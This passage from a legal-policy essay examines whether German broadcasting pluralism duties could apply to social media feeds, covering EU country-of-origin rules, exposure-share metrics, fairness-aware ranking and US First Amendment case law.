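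The German treaty's rules for intermediaries resemble the Austrian law in that they apply to every intermediary above a certain size. Busch and Oster concede this and suggest that the states could redraft the rules so that a duty binds a foreign provider only after a media authority has issued an order against it. An earlier German law on social networks did this for video-sharing platforms from other member states.

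They admit that redrafting would only reduce the problem, since each order would still have to satisfy Article 3(4). That would be easier for orders protecting minors, because the article mentions that aim but not pluralism. An authority that ordered TikTok to give unions more exposure would have to present the order as a matter of public policy. If the states want a diversity duty for feeds, they need a way to avoid Article 3 altogether.

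### The dispute over Article 1(6)

Busch and Oster rely on Article 1(6) of the directive, under which the directive "does not affect" national measures that serve the defence of pluralism, if they respect EU law. They conclude that the country-of-origin principle does not apply to such measures at all.

The digital industry takes the opposite view. BVDW, a German trade association, responded to the states' plans for a new media treaty in its *Stellungnahme zu den Eckpunkten des Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrags (Teil 2)* (2026). It argues that providers should follow the law of their home state, because they would otherwise face many different national regimes, which it says would hit small and innovative companies hardest. It wants regulators to use the EU's existing rules on systemic risk instead of creating new German duties. BVDW cites the Airbnb judgment, but that case was not about pluralism,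 and the association does not discuss Article 1(6). The Commission and Spotify have argued against Busch and Oster's reading in more detail.

Their textual argument begins with Article 1(5), just before Article 1(6), which lists subjects, such as taxation, to which the directive "shall not apply". If the legislature had wanted to exclude pluralism, it could have added pluralism to that list. It also left pluralism out of the annex, which exempts copyright and some other subjects from the country-of-origin principle. The media authority in Berlin replies that Article 1(5) was already in the first draft and that lawmakers added Article 1(6) later. The Verwaltungsgericht Berlin found that this does not explain why they chose different words.

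The Commission also relies on the condition that national measures must respect EU law. The directive is part of EU law, so in the Commission's view a measure to protect pluralism must also respect the country-of-origin principle. This reading leaves Article 1(6) with almost no effect, because the article would protect a national measure from the directive only if the measure already complied with the directive. Germany would not need the article to regulate companies based in Germany either, because Article 3 already allows that. The Commission answers that the clause emphasises how much the EU values pluralism, but the Berlin court doubted that a provision about measures the directive "does not affect" could be merely symbolic.

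Recital 63, which helps to interpret the directive, supports the German side. It says that the directive should not hinder national measures that pursue social, cultural and democratic goals. But it requires those measures to conform to EU law, so it leaves the main disagreement unresolved.

The best evidence for Busch and Oster's reading is the Court's 2025 judgment in *Amazon EU*. To protect cultural diversity, France had set minimum fees for delivering books. The EU's Services Directive of 2006 contains a clause almost identical to Article 1(6), including the words "does not affect" and the condition about EU law. The Court held that this clause takes the French measure outside the scope of that directive, even though the directive separately lists activities to which it "shall not apply".

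The Court might still decide differently this time, because the country-of-origin principle is central to the E-Commerce Directive, whereas the EU legislature dropped a similar principle from the Services Directive before adopting it. An exception for pluralism would therefore weaken the E-Commerce Directive more, and the Court has so far interpreted exceptions to the principle strictly. On the text alone, though, Busch and Oster have the better argument, because their reading gives Article 1(6) some legal effect.

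They also call Irish regulation notoriously lax and argue that the German constitution obliges the state to protect fundamental rights against dangers from abroad, including threats to media pluralism. This argument explains why Germany wants the power, but it carries less weight at the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which interprets the directive in the same way for all member states.

### Does the DSA close the field?

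Even if Article 1(6) removes the first obstacle, the DSA may pose a second. According to its recital 9, the regulation fully harmonises the rules for intermediary services in the areas it covers, and member states should not add their own requirements. The recital makes an exception for national laws that serve a different legitimate public interest, as the German parliament's research service notes (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestags, 2026).

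Busch and Oster place the German rules within this exception. In their view, the DSA aims at a safe and trustworthy online environment, while the treaty aims at diversity of opinion. They also point out that full harmonisation would create a gap. A network with three million users in Germany and 20 million in the EU is large enough for the treaty's rules on intermediaries but too small for the DSA's risk duties. If the DSA blocked the treaty, no diversity rule would apply to that network.

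The two aims overlap more than this suggests, because Article 34 of the DSA expressly lists media pluralism among the interests at risk. A platform could argue that the EU has already decided how to protect pluralism, through risk assessments and Commission supervision. Busch and Oster reply that the EU lacks the power to settle the matter exhaustively. Whether they are right depends on how far the EU's internal-market power reaches, which is also at issue in the Hungarian case.

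The Court of Justice can address both obstacles in the Spotify case about the German transparency rules, but it does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026. If the Court adopts the Commission's reading of Article 1(6), Germany could apply such rules directly only to intermediaries established in Germany or outside the EU. Germany would then have to persuade Ireland or the EU legislature to regulate the large networks.

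Even if the Court accepts Busch and Oster's reading, a German measure must still respect the freedom to provide services across borders. The European Commission (2020) told Germany that a state relying on Article 1(6) must show that its measure genuinely and objectively protects media pluralism and is proportionate. A duty to publish ranking criteria could pass this test fairly easily. A duty to move certain groups' posts up the feed interferes much more with the service, so Germany would need stronger evidence that the feed harms pluralism and that a milder rule would not be enough.

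The Court could also decide that pluralism measures are exempt from the country-of-origin principle but that Article 27 of the DSA does not allow a second set of disclosure rules. Germany could then no longer impose its transparency duty on platforms, but a duty to represent groups might survive because the DSA has no equivalent.

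## What would the airtime duty demand of a feed if applied word for word?

Applied word for word, the airtime duty would require a platform to give every significant group an adequate say in its feed. To check this, someone would have to decide which groups are significant, what counts as having a say, which feed to measure and what share is adequate. The same feed can pass or fail depending on these choices. Suppose the duty binds a large video platform in Germany, leaving aside whether a feed is enough like a television channel for this to make sense.

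### Which groups, and what counts as their say

For parties, a regulator could start from an official list. The Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025) gives the final results for 29 parties, from the CDU to a party for rejuvenation research whose share rounds to zero. They can hardly all be significant, so the regulator would need a cut-off. Requiring seats in the Bundestag would exclude the FDP and the BSW, while requiring one percent of the vote would include the Free Voters and an animal-protection party.

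Membership could serve as a cut-off for unions, churches and environmental groups, but not for a farmers' protest made up of thousands of private accounts sharing a hashtag. The platform would also have to assign accounts to groups, which is easy for a party's official channel but harder for a mayor who posts about both official business and her private life, or for a fan page that nobody in the party runs.

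Significant groups must "come to speak", which in a feed could mean posts by a group, posts about it or posts that share its view. Suppose a feed shows ten equally weighted political posts. Party A wrote two of them, both about itself. Four are attacks on A by its opponents, one is by a journalist who supports A's tax plan, and three have nothing to do with A. Counting by author gives A 20 percent. Counting by subject gives it 70 percent, though four of those seven posts attack it. Counting by viewpoint gives it 30 percent, because the journalist's post counts along with A's own two.

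Counting by author fits the wording best, but the speaker is not always the owner of the account. When *Tagesschau* posts an interview with a union leader, the union speaks through ARD's account, and software that checks only account names will miss it. Counting by viewpoint arguably fits the purpose better, because the Constitutional Court wanted existing opinions to be expressed, whoever voices them. But a person or a language model must then decide what each post argues, which is difficult with a sarcastic ten-second clip.

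*§ 59 Meinungsvielfalt, regionale Fenster* only requires channels to "consider" minority views, so a feed might comply by showing them occasionally, with no minimum share.

### The exposure share

A simple count treats the top of a feed like the bottom, although many users never scroll that far. The exposure share corrects for this by giving each post a weight that depends on its rank:

w = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

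exposure share of a group = sum of the weights of its posts ÷ sum of the weights of all political posts

The top post has a weight of 1, the third 0.5 and the eighth about 0.315. Suppose a feed of ten posts contains three political ones, with party A at ranks 1 and 8 and party B at rank 3. By count, A has two of the three political posts, or 67 percent. By weight, A has 1 + 0.315 = 1.315 and B has 0.5, so A's exposure share is 1.315 / 1.815, or about 72 percent. If B's post swapped places with A's top post, A would still have 67 percent by count but only 45 percent by weight.

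The logarithm is a convention from research on search engines. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), an overview of the field, treats it as one case of a general method that weights each position by the fraction of users who look at it. A regulator could therefore measure that fraction instead of using the formula. The choice matters because a weight of 1/rank, which falls faster, would raise A's share in the example to 77 percent.

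*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check on the logarithmic weights. Its 585 participants saw screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, each with ten posts, and picked one to three posts they wanted to read more about. Different participants saw the same posts at different ranks. Moving a post from the top to ranks 6 to 10 lowered its odds of being picked by about 40 percent. The weights fall by 64 to 71 percent over the same distance, so they may exaggerate the advantage of the top position. But participants had up to two minutes with a short page, whereas someone scrolling on a phone may never reach the eighth post. The study also measured which posts people chose to read more about, not which ones they glanced at.

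TikTok fills the screen with one video at a time, so the platform can tell which videos it played and could count them. Counting the seconds that people watched would also hold the platform responsible when users swipe a party's video away.

Each group's share of exposure stays the same if a platform cuts every group's posts by the same proportion, so a literal version of the duty would also need a minimum amount of political content.

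### Which feed is the channel?

The duty applies "in the full-range channels". On a platform, the channel could be one user's feed, all feeds together, or the default feed that a new account receives before the system has any data about the user.

Suppose 90 percent of the political posts one user sees come from party A and 10 percent from party B, while another user sees the reverse. If both see the same number of political posts, A's pooled share across the two feeds is 50 percent, although neither feed is balanced. A platform that showed both users an even mix would have the same pooled share.

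The result also depends on how the regulator combines the feeds. If the first user sees 300 political posts a month and the second sees 100, A has 270 + 10 = 280 of the 400 posts, or 70 percent. This method gives heavy users more influence. The average of the two users' shares, which counts each user equally, is still 50 percent.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) encountered a similar problem in real data from Twitter, before it became X, when comparing the chronological feed with the engagement-based one. Accounts that the study could not classify as left or right apparently reached more users in the engagement-based feed but had fewer exposures in total, so whether they gained or lost depends on whether one counts users or exposures.

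Pooling users' feeds follows the logic of external pluralism, but the comparison is imperfect because users cannot see each other's feeds the way newspaper readers can see rival papers at the newsagent's. Measuring each feed separately amounts to internal pluralism and fits the Constitutional Court's concern with how individuals form their opinions. Applied literally, however, the duty would oddly exempt some of the narrowest feeds on the platform, since a feed of only football clips would count as a specialist channel.

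A duty for each feed would also need a set period for measuring compliance. A person who sees five political posts a week cannot hear from seven parties in that time, however the platform orders the posts. Over three months, the same person sees about 65 posts, and a party entitled to 5 percent should have about three of them.

The default feed is the easiest to test, since anyone can open a new account and look at it. But it changes as soon as the system starts tailoring it to what the user likes, so a platform could balance the default feed and leave every established user's feed unchanged.

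### Adequate compared with what?

Whether 72 percent is adequate depends on the baseline, the share a group is considered to deserve. The table compares six possible baselines for the seven largest parties, counting the CDU and CSU as one. The vote and seat columns use the official 2025 result, rescaled so that the seven parties' shares add up to 100 percent. The graduated equality column applies the half rule for election spots and gives the BSW and the FDP a quarter of the largest party's amount, as the smallest parties got in the earlier example. The figures for posts, followers and exposure are invented.

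| Party | Equal shares | Votes | Seats | Graduated equality | Posts published | Followers | Exposure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 14.3% | 30% | 33% | 26% | 20% | 14% | 23% |
| AfD | 14.3% | 22% | 24% | 19% | 30% | 32% | 26% |
| SPD | 14.3% | 17% | 19% | 15% | 14% | 10% | 14% |
| Greens | 14.3% | 12% | 14% | 13% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Left | 14.3% | 9% | 10% | 13% | 14% | 22% | 13% |
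| BSW | 14.3% | 5% | 0% | 7% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| FDP | 14.3% | 5% | 0% | 7% | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| Parties with too little exposure | BSW, FDP | CDU/CSU | CDU/CSU, SPD | none | none | Left | |

In the last row, exposure is assumed to be adequate if it reaches four fifths of the baseline. The feed passes under graduated equality and the supply of posts but fails under the other four baselines, and the parties with a complaint are different under almost every one. The AfD's exposure is above its share of the vote, but that alone does not breach the duty, which guarantees groups a minimum and sets no maximum. The excess matters only if it leaves another party below its minimum.

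Equal shares are simple, but the Constitutional Court never required them, and the result depends heavily on which parties are counted. An equal split among all 29 parties would give each about 3.4 percent. Vote shares have democratic authority, but a party founded since the last election would get nothing. Allocating by seats would exclude even more parties. The BSW and the FDP together won more than 9 percent of the second votes but no seats, so the platform could hide both.

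A baseline using the number of posts reflects what each party contributes, but a party can double its posts much more easily than its voters. Follower counts reflect what users have chosen, but they favour whoever built an audience first, and a party can buy fake followers.

For parties, graduated equality is the easiest standard to defend, because German law already uses it to distribute airtime. It does not work for unions, churches or employers, because they have no election results. A regulator could leave the parties out and compare the unions' exposure with that of the employers' associations, but it would still need a reason to choose an equal split over, say, one based on membership numbers.

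### How a platform would change the ranking

To comply, a platform would probably change the final ordering, the last of the four steps that build a feed. It would label each political post with the group it represents, then look for the order with the highest predicted relevance among those that give every group its minimum exposure.

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, worked out an efficient way to solve this kind of problem. Their method does not settle on one fixed order but calculates the probability Pᵢⱼ that post i appears at position j. If uᵢ is the predicted relevance of post i and wⱼ the weight of position j, the computer maximises

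Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ Pᵢⱼ wⱼ

The system draws the order of posts at random. The probabilities it uses must give each post exactly one position and make the groups' expected exposure meet the chosen condition.

In the three-post example, suppose party B must get at least 40 percent. The original order gives it 28 percent, and swapping its post with A's top post gives it 55 percent. If the platform uses the swapped order 45 percent of the time, B gets 40 percent on average, although neither order gives it exactly that share.

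Swapping the posts lowers the feed's predicted relevance. Suppose A's top post has a predicted relevance of 0.30 and B's post 0.24, and the feed's ten posts total 1.04 after weighting by position. Each swap then reduces the total by (0.30 − 0.24) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.03, or about 3 percent. Swapping 45 percent of the time reduces it by about 1.3 percent on average.

Singh and Joachims found an even smaller loss in an example with six job applicants, whose predicted relevance ran from 0.81 down to 0.76. The three men ranked just above the three women, and with the logarithmic weights this tiny lead gave the men about 64 percent of the exposure. Giving men and women the same average exposure lowered the ranking's quality score by 0.4 percent, from 3.8193 to 3.8031. But their rule ignores relevance, so it would produce the same order even if the women's relevance were close to zero, with an irrelevant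 candidate in roughly every second place.

Their rule equalises average exposure per item, so in a feed, a party that published twice as many posts as another would get twice the exposure. A platform using graduated equality would instead have to set minimum shares of exposure for whole groups, which the same method can handle.

Sometimes no ordering of the posts satisfies the duty. With two posts from A and one from B in a feed of ten, B's share must fall between 15 and 63 percent, whatever the order. If the candidate posts include none from the employers' associations, the platform cannot give them a say by reordering and would have to bring in posts from elsewhere.

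The loss of relevance also depends on whether the duty treats each user's feed or all feeds together as the channel. Suppose the two users who see 90 percent of their preferred party and 10 percent of the other each see ten political posts of equal weight, with a predicted relevance of 0.30 for the preferred party's posts and 0.10 for the other's. If the duty requires a pooled share of 50 percent, the platform already complies and loses no relevance. If it requires an even split in each feed, the total relevance of each user's political posts falls from 2.8 to 2.0, or by 29 percent. If political posts account for a tenth of a feed's predicted relevance, the whole feed loses about 3 percent. A platform free to choose would pick the pooled share, which it could meet by sending each party's posts to that party's own supporters.

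Predicted relevance is the platform's estimate of how users will react, so lowering it may not drive anyone away. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,386 people in the United States. A browser extension changed their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers over six months around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings, which favoured, for example, constructive posts or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

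On average across the five rankings, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences. None of the rankings enforced a share for each party, so these figures do not measure the effect of an airtime duty. They do weaken the argument that any reordering for a public purpose would ruin a platform's business.

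The reordering could also happen outside the platform's servers. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) describes a method that reorders a finished feed to make it more credible while maintaining engagement. The method does not need the platform's original scores, so it could run in a browser extension. A tool for group representation could work similarly, but it would reach only the people who install it and could not promote a post that the platform never delivered.

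### What legal scholars would put in the feed

Legal scholars who want more diversity in feeds have mostly avoided proposing shares for groups. Mafi Gudarzi (2022), in *Vielfaltssicherung in sozialen Netzwerken*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Cologne, considers a general clause for social networks modelled on section 59(1) and rejects it because, without specific duties, it would hardly influence anyone's behaviour. If regulators filled the gap case by case, platforms could not foresee their obligations, and regulators would be making decisions that belong to the legislature. The table of baselines supports this objection, because the CDU/CSU, the Left or no party at all has too little exposure depending on which baseline the regulator chooses.

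Mafi Gudarzi also regards diversity as an ideal that cannot be measured exactly. The thesis therefore proposes favouring journalistic reporting on politics, whatever its slant. When a politician's comment on an election result appears in someone's feed, the platform would show reports on the same subject next to it, drawn at random from a pool of journalistic sources. Users could ignore them. For parties, the thesis also discusses separate windows outside the curated feed, modelled on third-party airtime in broadcasting.

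In 2019, the law scholars Schwartmann, Hermann and Mühlenbeck proposed a two-pillar model in which a platform keeps its personalised feed but must also offer a non-personalised one with a balanced mix of sources. Germany's Data Ethics Commission made a similar recommendation that year, that platforms offer a balanced selection at least as an additional option.

Mafi Gudarzi doubts that a separate feed would achieve much, because users can ignore it and because those who see a misleading post in one feed may never see the reply in the other. If party B has an exposure share of 28 percent in the ordinary feed and 40 percent in the balanced one, but only 5 percent of political viewing happens in the balanced one, B's overall share rises to just 28.6 percent.

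Reports placed next to political posts would be harder to miss, and Stray and colleagues have tested a similar approach. One of their five rankings inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources, matched to topics that interested the user. This ranking reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by a small but statistically significant amount.

Even so, this would not fulfil the airtime duty as written. It gives more exposure to journalists, and a union is heard only if they let it speak. A random draw also needs a baseline. If one outlet has 200 reports in the pool and another has ten, the first will appear twenty times as often, unless the system draws the outlet before the report.

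Someone must settle these details before engineers can write the software. Rhein, Dreyer and Schulz (2021), in *Rechtliche Vorgaben für die Gestaltung von Software öffentlich-rechtlicher Medienplattformen*, examine this problem for the online services of Germany's public broadcasters. The broadcasters themselves turn their broad statutory mandate into concrete plans. For new or substantially changed online services, they must follow a procedure with public participation and an expert review. Section 59 has no such procedure for private channels. If a platform could define the terms itself, it could choose pooled exposure and the supply of posts, and it would not have to change the feed in the table.

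## Where does the comparison with broadcasting fail?

The comparison fails mainly because broadcasters let groups speak through journalism, which feeds do not supply, and because a duty for feeds would require a regulator to decide how much of the feed each political group gets. Feeds also lack a common programme and have unlimited room for posts, but these differences matter less than they seem to, because the Federal Constitutional Court did not base the German rules only on a common programme and limited room.

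### A feed has no common programme

When a union leader speaks on a full-range channel at 8.15 pm, everyone watching hears her, including people who dislike unions. A feed can show the same speech to two million union members and nobody else. The constitutional lawyer Thomas Vesting makes this point in a chapter of *Demokratie und Öffentlichkeit im 21. Jahrhundert* (2022), edited by Spiecker gen. Döhmann, Westland and Campos. In his view, social networks have replaced the fixed programme and its stable audience with short exchanges that users create together and can disappear as quickly as they form.

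Mafi Gudarzi compares television to a campfire that people gather around, and the feed to a sparkler on each private screen. Gudarzi nevertheless concludes that the Court's main reasons for regulating broadcasting, which are its wide reach, topicality and suggestive force, also apply to Facebook. Television's suggestive force comes from moving pictures and sound, whereas Facebook's comes from a selection that seems to match the user's interests and from friends' visible reactions.

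The best-known evidence for this force is an experiment that Facebook and outside researchers ran with 61 million users on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Most of them saw a reminder to vote at the top of their feed, with pictures of friends who had clicked "I Voted". Public voting records suggest that the reminder raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points compared with users who saw no message. The effect on each person was tiny, but one company's decision reached tens of millions of people on the same day.

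Users of a platform see different feeds, but the same ranking rule produces all of them. If engineers give replies more weight, everyone's feed changes. The lack of a common programme mainly makes supervision harder. Anyone can record an evening on RTL, but nobody outside the platform can see what millions of other users saw.

### Posts are not scarce, but attention is

If a channel gives the employers' associations ten more minutes, someone else gets ten fewer, whereas the unions can upload a thousand videos to a platform without displacing anyone else's. Vesting therefore rejects the idea that digital media narrow the range of content. He mentions Rezo, a YouTuber who did not need a broadcaster to give him a slot and whose 2019 video attacking the CDU reached ten times as many people as an average edition of Markus Lanz's talk show.

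Viewing time is still scarce. Someone who watches TikTok for half an hour, at 20 seconds a video, sees 90 videos, and the platform largely decides which ones. But scarcity alone cannot justify a duty to give political groups space, because newspapers also have only one front page, and no group has a claim to space on it. Justifying a duty for feeds therefore also requires showing that users have no easy alternative.

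In *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf eines Medienstaatsvertrages der Rundfunkkommission der Länder*, their response to the states' 2018 draft treaty, the media lawyers Cornils and Liesem apply such a test to cable networks. They accept rules that reserve capacity for particular channels only if viewers are locked in and cannot easily reach the same content another way on the same device. A user who misses a union's posts can open its website in seconds, so a duty for feeds fails a strict version of this test. It is more likely to pass if the test considers where people get their information, which depends more on the platform's power than on any shortage of space.

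### Users and parties also cause imbalance

A broadcaster chooses its guests and is responsible for that choice. What appears in a feed also depends on what people follow and watch, and on how much each party publishes. Suppose party A posts 60 videos a month, party B posts 20, and the platform shows each video to 10,000 people. A gets 600,000 views and B gets 200,000, so A has 75 percent of the views even though the ranking treats every video alike.

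Mafi Gudarzi replies that platforms share responsibility for such results because their ranking amplifies them. Users rarely state what they want, so platforms infer it from their behaviour and decide which behaviour counts.

The airtime duty does not depend on fault. A full-range channel must give the churches a say even if viewers would rather watch a crime series. In 1986 the Constitutional Court expected channels that rely on advertising to neglect small audiences, so viewers' preferences were part of the reason for the rules. A platform accused of discrimination can defend itself by showing that it treated everyone alike, but that would do little to show that it had met a duty to represent groups.

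A more serious difficulty is that a platform depends on what others upload, whereas a broadcaster can send a reporter to a group that rarely speaks up. If party B in the example had a right to 40 percent of the 800,000 views, the platform would have to give each of B's videos 16,000 views and each of A's only 8,000. B would benefit from publishing less, and its share would be guaranteed whether or not anyone liked its videos.

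### Parties on platforms do not need journalists

On television, an interviewer can interrupt a party leader, quote the other side's figures and repeat the question. Vesting traces the German model to Konrad Hesse, the constitutional judge who prepared several of the Court's broadcasting decisions from the 1980s onwards. In Hesse's model, parties, associations, the press and broadcasters combine opinions before those opinions reach the public, and most individuals only listen.

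Politicians can now bypass this system. Vesting quotes Ted Cruz, then a candidate for US president, who said in January 2016 that social media let politicians go "directly to the people". The Brazilian politician Carla Zambelli reported reaching about 90 million people through Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in February 2020, while the country's nine largest newspapers had just under 1.5 million readers between them.

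If a platform had to give every significant party an adequate say, the simplest method would be to promote the parties' own videos. The duty would then guarantee propaganda an audience. A journalist can correct a false claim about crime during an interview, but a platform that promotes a party's video spreads any false claims in it uncorrected.

German law already gives propaganda some guaranteed reach through election spots. But the spots are short, recognisable as party advertising and limited to the campaign, whereas a duty for feeds would apply all year and mix party videos with posts from friends and family. This difference remains a strong objection to copying the airtime duty. Lawmakers could instead favour journalism about politics, as Mafi Gudarzi proposes, but then the groups would lose the direct say that the duty is meant to give them.

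Vesting goes further and doubts that a model built around large organisations still describes how people form opinions. His examples only partly support this. Cruz, Zambelli and Christian Lindner, whose 1.3 million followers he also cites, were all party politicians. Rezo fits the argument better. The examples suggest that parties now depend less on journalists, but they don't suggest that parties have lost their influence.

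### Can the law make people look?

Article 5 of the Basic Law protects the right to choose one's sources of information, including the right to ignore a source. Cornils and Liesem argue that regulation clearly goes too far when it confronts citizens with particular information and lets nobody opt out. Mafi Gudarzi considers the interference slight because users can scroll past the extra posts and still find everything else. Television viewers can likewise change channels when a party spot comes on.

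The practical dispute is over whether users may switch off the additional posts. Those who most dislike the other side would probably do so first, but a law that prevents this needs a stronger justification, such as evidence that exposure to other views helps.

American researchers have tested exposure to opposing views, with mixed results. In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Democrats and Republicans to follow an automated Twitter account for a month that reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media and campaign groups on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but by too little to rule out chance.

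In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, an experiment with 37,494 Facebook users, Ro'ee Levy (2021) randomly offered participants subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side made people less hostile towards the opposing party but did not detectably change their political opinions. Even after people subscribed to an outlet from the other side, Facebook's ranking showed them fewer of that outlet's posts than of posts from outlets they agreed with.

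*Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, run with Meta, that changed the feeds of 23,377 users around the 2020 US presidential election. For three months, these users saw about a third less content from like-minded sources and somewhat more from the other side. This had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, which included hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims.

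Exposure can backfire, but it does not usually seem to. The stream that backfired included many politicians and campaigners, so it was closer to what a party quota would deliver than Levy's news outlets were. This is a reason to prefer journalism to party posts, but only a tentative one, because the experiments also differed in other ways. None of them tested a quota or took place in a country with as many parties as Germany.

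The results give little reason to hope that a duty would reduce political division. They matter less if the aim is to give groups a fair chance to be heard, because that does not require changing anyone's mind.

### A regulator would have to set the shares

Suppose a media authority sets an opposition party's minimum exposure at 15 percent, then reinterprets the law and lowers it to 10. Millions of feeds could change overnight without any user noticing, whereas viewers and rival parties would soon complain if a television channel dropped the same party from its talk shows. Mafi Gudarzi warns that a state that tries too hard to keep public debate open may end up manipulating it.

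German broadcasting law has safeguards against this danger, including independent authorities and, for election spots, the rule of graduated equality. The Constitution also does not require the State to stay out of the media completely. In Mafi Gudarzi's view, lawmakers may favour neutral categories such as political, cultural or educational content, as long as they do not favour a particular opinion.

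A formula based on election results does not favour an opinion in this sense, and it leaves the regulator little discretion. But unions, churches and protest movements have no election results, so an authority would have to judge their importance.

In broadcasting, the vague word "adequate" limits the state's influence because regulators hardly ever enforce it and editors decide what it means in practice. Engineers cannot program a feed to give groups an "adequate" share until someone supplies a number or a method for calculating one. The objection about state influence is therefore stronger for feeds than for television if the law sets shares for groups, but much weaker if the law only favours a broad category such as political news.

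### Platforms have rights of their own

Mafi Gudarzi argues that media freedom protects how platforms rank content, in addition to the communication and business freedoms they have under German law. This would normally prevent the State from ordering them to distribute particular content. Under the thesis, the State could still impose a duty that adds to a platform's own selection without replacing it, does not ruin the business and leaves room for platforms with their own political line.

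In broadcasting, the Constitutional Court lets lawmakers take precautions before anyone has proved harm. Mafi Gudarzi rejects this approach for social networks, arguing that a legislature must show that the interests of users or content providers are actually at risk and that its remedy is proportionate. On this view, weak evidence would be a bigger problem for a new duty on feeds than it was for the broadcasting rules of the 1980s.

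American constitutional law leaves much less room for such duties. Texas had barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had restricted how they could treat candidates and news organisations. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts because they had not properly examined everything the laws covered. The orders blocking enforcement stayed in place, according to the lawyers Sieff, Kumar and Gossett (2024) in *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms*.

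A majority of five justices also said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, even if it uses an algorithm. Texas wanted to correct what its officials saw as a bias against conservatives, but the majority held that correcting the mix of opinions among private speakers is "no job for government". American courts would probably strike down a duty to give political groups an adequate say in a feed, because its aim would be much the same as that of the Texas law.

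In 1969 the US Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover controversial issues fairly, largely because frequencies were scarce. Five years later it struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply in newspapers. In *Moody* it treated curated feeds more like newspapers than broadcasters. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held since 1981 that lawmakers must protect diversity in broadcasting even when frequencies are not scarce. The American judges mainly fear government control of debate, while the German judges also expect lawmakers to prevent private control.

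*Moody* does not settle the matter for every feed. The majority did not consider algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", according to *Online speech showdown*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. EFF, a digital-rights group, reads the decision the same way. In *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online Platform Company Activities as Protected Expression*, the privacy organisation EPIC says the government may still have other valid reasons to regulate curation.

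If a platform company blames its users for an imbalance, saying the feed only follows their clicks, it weakens its claim that the feed expresses the company's own views. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about companies that leave moderation decisions to AI. Busch and Oster, by contrast, argue that under German law people and companies keep their fundamental rights when they use an AI system to communicate, even though the system itself has none.

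### Dominant feeds and the reasons behind the broadcasting rules

Some reasons for regulating television apply even more strongly to a handful of large feeds. Busch and Oster explain that such platforms grow because each new user makes a social network more useful to the others, a larger audience attracts more advertisers, and serving one more user costs almost nothing. A competitor has to spend heavily to enter the market and may never recover the money. The Constitutional Court exempted the press partly because Germany had many competing newspapers. Dissatisfied users of a large network cannot create an equivalent as easily, because their contacts stay behind.

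Large social networks also reach many people who see little television news. In a 2025 survey cited by Busch and Oster, 74 percent of young people in Germany said they came across political information on social media, compared with 46 percent for newspapers or television. But the 2025 JIM study, a regular survey of 12- to 19-year-olds, found that they learn about world events mainly by talking to friends and family.

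Vesting criticises the Constitutional Court for stating in 2018 and 2021, without engaging closely with the research, that the platform economy encourages monopolies. He cites Google, which has digitised about 25 million books and lets people find newspapers from all over the world. These examples show how much content is available, but not whether many companies decide what people notice. TikTok's rapid rise supports him better because it shows that a new network can still succeed, though users may only be exchanging one dominant feed for another.

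The fear of filter bubbles, in which an algorithm shows people only what they already believe, is a weak basis for a new duty. Busch and Oster report that researchers have not clearly shown that filter bubbles exist, and that some studies suggest social media expose people to more opposing views. Cornils and Liesem reached a similar conclusion in 2018. Börnchen and colleagues also stress confirmation bias, people's own preference for information that fits their beliefs. Nyhan and colleagues found that the median American Facebook user in 2020 got about half of all content from like-minded sources and 15 percent from sources with opposing views. They also found that little of what users saw was political.

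Mafi Gudarzi accepts that filter bubbles may affect only a small fraction of users but still believes the Constitution calls for regulation, because democracy is at stake. The evidence fits better with the position of Cornils and Liesem, who think lawmakers may guard against such an uncertain danger but do not have to.

A feed can also be one-sided without any personal bubbles. If 90 percent of the political posts that every user saw came from party A, supporters of all parties would see the same mix, but the platform could still have a highly unbalanced influence on public opinion.

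### Would the ban on unbalanced influence work better?

Section 59(2) of the treaty forbids a single private channel from influencing public opinion in a highly unbalanced way. A similar ban for feeds would avoid several difficulties with the airtime duty. It would not require a complete list of significant groups or a minimum share for each, and the platform would not have to promote party videos all year round. The authority would intervene only in extreme cases.

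Suppose a platform's owner secretly boosts one party, and its share of political exposure rises from 20 to 60 percent within a week. A regulator applying the airtime duty would have to work out how much exposure each of the other parties deserved. Under a ban on unbalanced influence, the regulator could start by measuring the boost's effect, comparing the feed with what the same ranking would have shown without it.

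The case is harder if the party reaches 60 percent because it publishes more and users like its videos. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to prohibit only an imbalance that the platform creates or any extreme imbalance on a large platform. The narrower version respects users' choices and requires less judgement about the correct political balance. The broader one is closer to the broadcasting rule, which applies regardless of why a channel is unbalanced, but it again raises the problem of choosing a baseline.

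Either version would need new legislation, because section 59(2) applies only to broadcasting. Regulators would also have to prove influence, and they could not do so with exposure figures alone. Lawmakers could ease that burden by banning highly unbalanced exposure on platforms above a certain size, on the assumption that such wide reach brings influence.

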